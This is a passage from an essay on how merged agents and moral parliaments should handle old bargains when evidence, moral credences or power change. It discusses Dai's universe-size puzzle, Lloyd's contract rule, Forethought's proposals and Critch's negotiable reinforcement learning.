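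Ngo also treats the agent as a single self that either keeps its word or doesn't. But in a merged agent, a promise is often made to one faction. A and B might break a promise to C while keeping every promise to each other, and their successors could easily tell the difference. Self-trust therefore protects C only if A or B might need C's cooperation later, or might soon be in C's position.

Even where trust is general, its value is limited. Suppose trust is worth 10 to the majority in each later round, and the majority values each round at 90% of the one before. All its future benefits from trust are then worth 90 today, so the majority will break a promise that requires it to give up more than that. A promise to share control of a successor could easily do so.

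The post suggests that an agent might keep promises without calculating like this each time. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who she is, without ever working out what one drink would do to her confidence in her future self. The founders might try to build an agent that treats the terms of the merger as part of who it is. This would make small temptations less dangerous, but the founders would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded. They would also have to hope that the agent's self-image survived when it learned more or rewrote itself. The post offers the link between identity and stable cooperation as a conjecture.

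Ngo's more practical reason for optimism is that an agent with more intelligence and resources can usually satisfy its past selves with a small share of what it has. That depends on what it promised. If the founders promised a faction a thousand computers, that is a tiny share once the agent has a billion, but if they promised 10% of all its computers, the amount owed grows as fast as the agent does. Founders who expected the agent to grow would probably insist on a percentage, because a fixed amount would leave them with almost none of the gains. But a fixed amount large enough to meet their most important needs might be safer, because a much richer majority would have little reason to take it back.

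## Should an old bargain hold when the evidence changes?

New evidence alone can make a faction want to reopen a bargain. In a puzzle Dai posed in 2014, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about future happiness almost as much as present happiness, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only about 10^120 computing operations, and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the small one, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the large one.

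Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount, but he still likes the deal as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe, and he thinks it does far more than that.

Dai noticed that delegates in a moral parliament would make the same kind of deal. Suppose someone's parliament has 40 utilitarian delegates and 60 egoist ones. The utilitarians could sell all 40 of their votes in the small universe for 10 extra votes in the large one. The egoists' average number of votes would rise from 60 to 75, while the utilitarians' would fall from 40 to 25, but the utilitarians would have 50 votes in the universe they care about most. If the evidence then comes to favour the small universe, as Dai thought it had in reality, the egoists hold all 100 votes and this person should live selfishly, despite still having 40% credence in utilitarianism.

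Dai had once thought that unlimited computation was quite possible, so the delegates who cared about the far future should have traded away their votes in a universe like ours. Yet Dai still cared about the far future. Either the parliament was not active then, or its delegates were not clever enough to make the trade. Should Dai now act as if they had made it?

Forbidding such deals doesn't solve the problem. Before the news, both groups of delegates preferred the trade to keeping their original votes, so an agent that bans trade follows a plan that all its theories rank below another available one. But if the agent allows trade, an old guess about physics may force it to ignore a theory it still finds plausible. Making deals conditional on what the agent discovers doesn't help, because this one already is. Because of this dilemma, Dai became more sceptical of moral parliaments and even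 wondered whether there is any correct way to handle moral uncertainty.

MEC avoids the dilemma if the theories share a scale, because it already gives utilitarianism more influence where more is at stake. But with 3^^^3 operations at stake, utilitarianism would control almost every decision until the agent was practically certain that the universe was small, which is the fanaticism the parliament was supposed to prevent.

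### Deals that nobody made

If the delegates actually made the deal, the agent could keep it. It is harder to say whether the agent is also bound by a deal they would have made but didn't. Updateless decision theory, which Dai helped to develop, suggests that it is, because an updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its evidence.

Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor will pay you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying gets you nothing now, but people who would pay make $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. By the same reasoning, the utilitarian delegates should give way in the small universe because the egoists would have given way in the large one.

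An important difference between the two cases is that the predictor could have paid out, since the coin could have landed heads, whereas the egoists could never have handed over any votes if the universe was always small. The utilitarians would be giving something up for a benefit in a universe that they now think doesn't exist. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a later post by Dai, accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument and suggests looking instead for ways to influence much larger universes, such as one that might be running ours as a simulation.

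The agent must also have been able to keep the other half of the bargain. Someone who already gives as much as they can bear to the far future couldn't give much more if they learned that the universe was large, so their utilitarian delegates would have had little reason to bargain for those extra votes.

It is also unclear how far back an updateless agent should place the imagined bargain. If the agent imagines bargaining before it knew any physics, a moral theory that gives most weight to enormous universes might have traded away its influence in every ordinary one. Dai had doubts about the updateless answer too, because it is counterintuitive, the theory behind it may be wrong, and nobody knows exactly how to apply it to humans.

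In response to the problem of small worlds, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. They don't apply this principle to Dai's puzzle, but it could exclude a bargain covering every possible discovery about physics, because nobody can decide on a plan that detailed. It wouldn't exclude a simple deal like Tom and Eve's.

An agent could instead ignore all past deals and let its theories bargain again using its current evidence. The utilitarians would then keep their 40 votes. But delegates who knew this would never give up anything now for a promise about later. They would lose the swaps across time that Jenny's delegates needed, and any deal that protected them against bad luck.

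### Does Lloyd's answer leave room for insurance?

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lloyd agreed that Dai's worry was serious, because an agent could end up governed by "the dead hand of her past empirical evidence". He proposed that the agent keep only the contracts that its theories' representatives would have signed if they had known what it knows now. The utilitarians would not have traded their votes in the actual universe for votes in one they knew didn't exist, so they keep their 40 votes, which solves Dai's puzzle.

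But some good deals are possible only when nobody knows what will happen. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of insuring a house against lightning. Before any lightning strikes, the owner and the insurer can both gain from a contract. An insurer who had known about the lightning would never have sold the policy, so Lloyd's rule seems to excuse the insurer from paying.

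We can test this with an example from Lloyd's working paper on property rights, where he develops the proposal. An agent has equal credence in two theories and 100 units of money to spend now on projects G and H. There is a 20% chance that it will later receive another 100 units, which it can spend only on I and J. Each unit has these values:

| Project | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
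| G (now) | 2 | 1 |
| H (now) | 1 | 2 |
| I (later) | 1 | −6 |
| J (later) | −16 | 1 |

Each representative controls half of any money that arrives. Without a contract, the first representative buys G and then I, and the second buys H and then J. On average, this is worth 0 to the first theory and 100 to the second. The main danger for the first theory is that the extra money will arrive and the second representative will spend half of it on J.

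The first representative can insure against this by buying 50 units of H instead of G, a loss of 50 for its theory. In return, the second promises to move about 25 units from J to I if the extra money arrives. That move would be worth about 429 to the first theory, or about 86 on average, since the money has a 20% chance of arriving. On average, the contract therefore gains the first theory about 36 and the second about 115.

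Now suppose the extra money arrives. If both representatives had known this in advance, the second would have demanded better terms. Lloyd calculates that they would have agreed to move only about 5 units to I, and under his rule the agent should move only that much. The first theory gets about 86 instead of 429. If the extra money hadn't arrived, the first theory would have lost its 50 and received nothing.

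If the first theory's representative expected the agent to follow this rule, they would value the promise at about 17 on average. Giving up 50 for it would leave the theory with −33, compared with 0 with no contract, so the representative would refuse. Both theories would then lose the gains from insurance.

Lloyd's model avoids this by having the representatives believe that the agent will rigorously enforce their contracts about later choices, so the first representative keeps buying insurance that will mostly not pay out. We can stipulate such a belief in a thought experiment, as with Bostrom's imaginary lottery, but the factions of a merged agent would probably stop buying insurance the first time the agent refused a claim.

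Lloyd defends the rule by arguing that a theory shouldn't benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance. But anyone who makes a successful insurance claim benefits from the insurer's earlier ignorance, and has usually paid for that benefit. His rule still works for ordinary swaps, such as Jenny's exchange of one decision for another, because knowing more about the future wouldn't have stopped her delegates from agreeing to it.

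Forethought suggests a middle course, a clause that would void a contract if one side seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed, but not if it was merely unlucky. The contract would still insure against bad luck, though someone would have to distinguish bad luck from a mistake. The clause probably wouldn't release the utilitarian delegates, because it seems to have been reasonable to think that the universe might support unlimited computation.

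Forethought also proposes limiting how much anyone can stake, for example to 10% of their future resources. With a similar limit on votes, the utilitarians could sell only 4 of their 40 votes in the small universe. They would gain less in the large one, but they would still have 36 votes if the universe turned out to be small.

The case for keeping an old deal is stronger for a merged agent than for one person deliberating, because a founder may have given up something real, or accepted a real risk, in return for a promise. Nobody is cheated when one person drops an imaginary contract. This is an inference from work on moral uncertainty, but research on jointly owned machines suggests the same conclusion.

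### Weights that follow the forecasts

Tom and Eve agree about the odds, but founders who disagree have another reason to make deals that depend on the evidence. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what this means for a machine that two parties build together, which could be people, companies or states.

Critch proves that any Pareto-optimal policy has two features. It uses each founder's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that founder's goals. It also changes the founders' weights as observations arrive, according to this rule:

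new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the founder gave to the observations

The machine multiplies each founder's starting weight by the probability that the founder gave to everything the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the founders have the same beliefs, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes, the weights never change.

Suppose two founders start with weights of 0.5 each, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. If the event happens, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If it doesn't happen, the new weights are 0.1 and 0.9. In the example of the cake that might be red or green, the robot gives one owner everything once that owner's weight passes two thirds, and 0.9 is well above that. The rule therefore carries out the bet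 that both owners wanted.

In the proof, an imaginary weighted coin decides which founder is right about everything. If it picks the first founder, the world works as that founder believes, and that founder's goals are the correct ones. The machine can't see the coin, so it has to infer the result from what it observes. Its best policy in this imaginary situation is also Pareto-optimal for the real founders. The changing weights are the machine's probabilities for each side of the coin, updated by Bayes' rule.

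Predicting the colour of a cake has no bearing on who deserves it. Critch points out that mixing facts and values in this way is normally considered a mistake, but that people may do something similar. If a person's mind worked like this, shifting towards one set of values after observing the world might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

Small disagreements can matter in the long run. Suppose the founders forecast 200 separate events, and the first gives each event a probability of 60% while the second gives each 50%. If 120 events happen, as the first founder expects, that founder's weight rises from 50% to about 98%. If 100 happen, as the second expects, the second founder's weight rises to about 98% instead. Each founder can therefore sign the deal expecting to end up with nearly all the influence.

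### What the losing founder sees

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this in a simple simulation of an agent moving around a grid with two goals. The first principal (their word for a founder) wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would fail and send the agent to a different square.

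In the first run, every move worked. The agent started towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. The first principal was certain those moves would succeed, whereas the second would have given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17%. The successes therefore made the first principal's weight about six times larger relative to the second's.

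In the second run, the world was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had considered this failure impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later evidence could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Founders should therefore be very reluctant to tell such an agent that they are certain of anything.

Desai and colleagues worried that a losing principal might be "tempted to end cooperation". To see how the agent's progress would look to that principal, they ran 100 simulations from each point along the agent's path, using the principal's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal would have remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected much less. In the second run, the first principal would have lost hope immediately. A referee for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, wanted more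 experiments, and these two runs do illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

The losing founder has no good complaint about the shift itself, because the founders agreed on the starting weights and the rule, and the machine has followed both. But the loser would still gain by reopening the deal. In the cake example, once the robot sees a red cake, the second owner gets nothing under the bet but would get 20 from a new agreement to share. If the owners had expected to renegotiate at that point, the bet would have been worthless and they would have had only the split.

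The loser may also think that the winner was just lucky. The second owner gave a red cake a 10% chance, and one event with a 10% chance isn't very surprising. After 200 forecasts, luck is a much less convincing explanation, but by then the loser may have almost no influence left.

Another referee doubted that people would accept this kind of deal, since they often prefer a fairer outcome even if it leaves some gains unclaimed. The referee also pointed out that the machine needs to know the founders' beliefs, which the founders may be unable or unwilling to state precisely. A third referee thought the rule would discourage lying, because a founder benefits from giving the machine a model that predicts well.

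Critch is less confident and lists honesty among the unsolved problems. The cake example supports him. Suppose the first owner thinks there is a 90% chance of a red cake but tells the robot 50%. If the cake is red, the first owner's weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and the robot still gives this owner the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, which is just above one third, so the robot splits the cake. The lie raises the first owner's expected value from 27 to 29 and lowers the second owner's from 27 to 18, which is worse than an even split.

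Critch also assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't, the other should learn from it before betting. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a summary from the research institute where Critch worked, notes that the rule gives a large advantage to whoever predicts the machine's observations best. Founders who know less might therefore want to trade some control for information, but it is unclear how they should do this.

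### Facts, moral credences and power

When a new fact settles a bet the founders made, the agent should adjust the weights as they agreed. If nobody had considered that the fact might emerge, the founders may have no forecasts to compare, and the factions may have to bargain again. The losing side will sometimes have a reason to claim that nobody foresaw an event when the deal covered it.

A moral parliament can also change because the agent changes its mind about ethics. Lloyd thinks that old contracts should lose some of their force when this happens. In one of his examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories receives 100 units of money now and 100 later. The first theory gets the most from project D, which is available only now, and the second gets the most from project F, which is available only later. A third project, E, is always available and has some value on both theories.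 The values per unit are:

| Project | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| D (now) | 10 | 1 |
| E (now or later) | 2 | 2 |
| F (later) | 1 | 10 |

If the representatives spend their shares separately, each theory gets 750. If they agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, each gets 1,100. Suppose they sign this contract, the agent spends the first 100 units on D, and its credence in the second theory then falls from 50% to 10%. The contract still requires the agent to spend the next 100 units on F. Lloyd would instead have the agent work out what the representatives would have agreed to if the credences had always been 90% and 10%. Under his bargaining rule, only about 51 units go to F.

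This seems reasonable for one person. The second theory's representative stands for an opinion that the person has mostly abandoned, so nobody would feel cheated. In a merged agent, though, the second faction would have given up its share of the first 100 units and received only about half of what it was promised, and a good argument against its goals wouldn't justify that.

Founders could still make deals whose terms depend on moral discoveries. Forethought gives the example of Ava, who would care much more about having resources if moral realism (roughly, the view that there are objective moral facts) turned out to be true, and Ben, whose moral motivation doesn't depend on it. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if realism is true and Ava will pay Ben if it is false, with an AI they both trust as the judge. Founders could similarly bet on which theory of consciousness is correct.

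A change in bargaining power is different from a change in evidence, because a faction can become stronger without predicting anything correctly or finding a better moral argument. Forethought describes two great powers that each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both powers value resources by order of magnitude, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so they would much prefer a deal that guarantees them 5,000 each.

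Once one side is clearly winning, it has no selfish reason to agree to a deal, and if it has already agreed to one, it has a strong reason to break it. But the deal was meant to protect the loser in this situation, so letting the winner renegotiate because it is now stronger would make that protection useless.

Regular reviews could cause the same problem. If the bargain expired after a fixed period, the founders could correct mistakes, but Forethought warns that the new deal would reflect whoever had become more powerful in the meantime. The parties might also race to strengthen their positions before the old deal expired.

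Critch's theorem doesn't settle how to deal with power, since giving everything to one founder is also Pareto optimal. His first open problem is how to account for what each founder could get without a deal. Those alternatives could change later, for example if one faction came to control enough computers to leave the merged agent and do well alone.

Evidence and power can change together. Suppose two factions start with equal weights and bet on whether a new chip design will work. The first gives it a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The design works, so the first faction's weight rises to 90%. If that faction also controls the factory that makes the chips, it might demand 99%. A record of the original forecasts would show that the bet justifies only the rise to 90%. But a faction with 90% of the weight may control most of what the agent does, including how it protects that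 record.

Founders who worried about this could limit how much any faction can lose. A minimum weight might not be enough, because the robot gives nothing to an owner whose weight is 20%. A guaranteed share of the resources would give a losing faction a reason to stay in the agreement. But the founders would have to make smaller bets, which would look wasteful to each of them at the start, when each expected to win.
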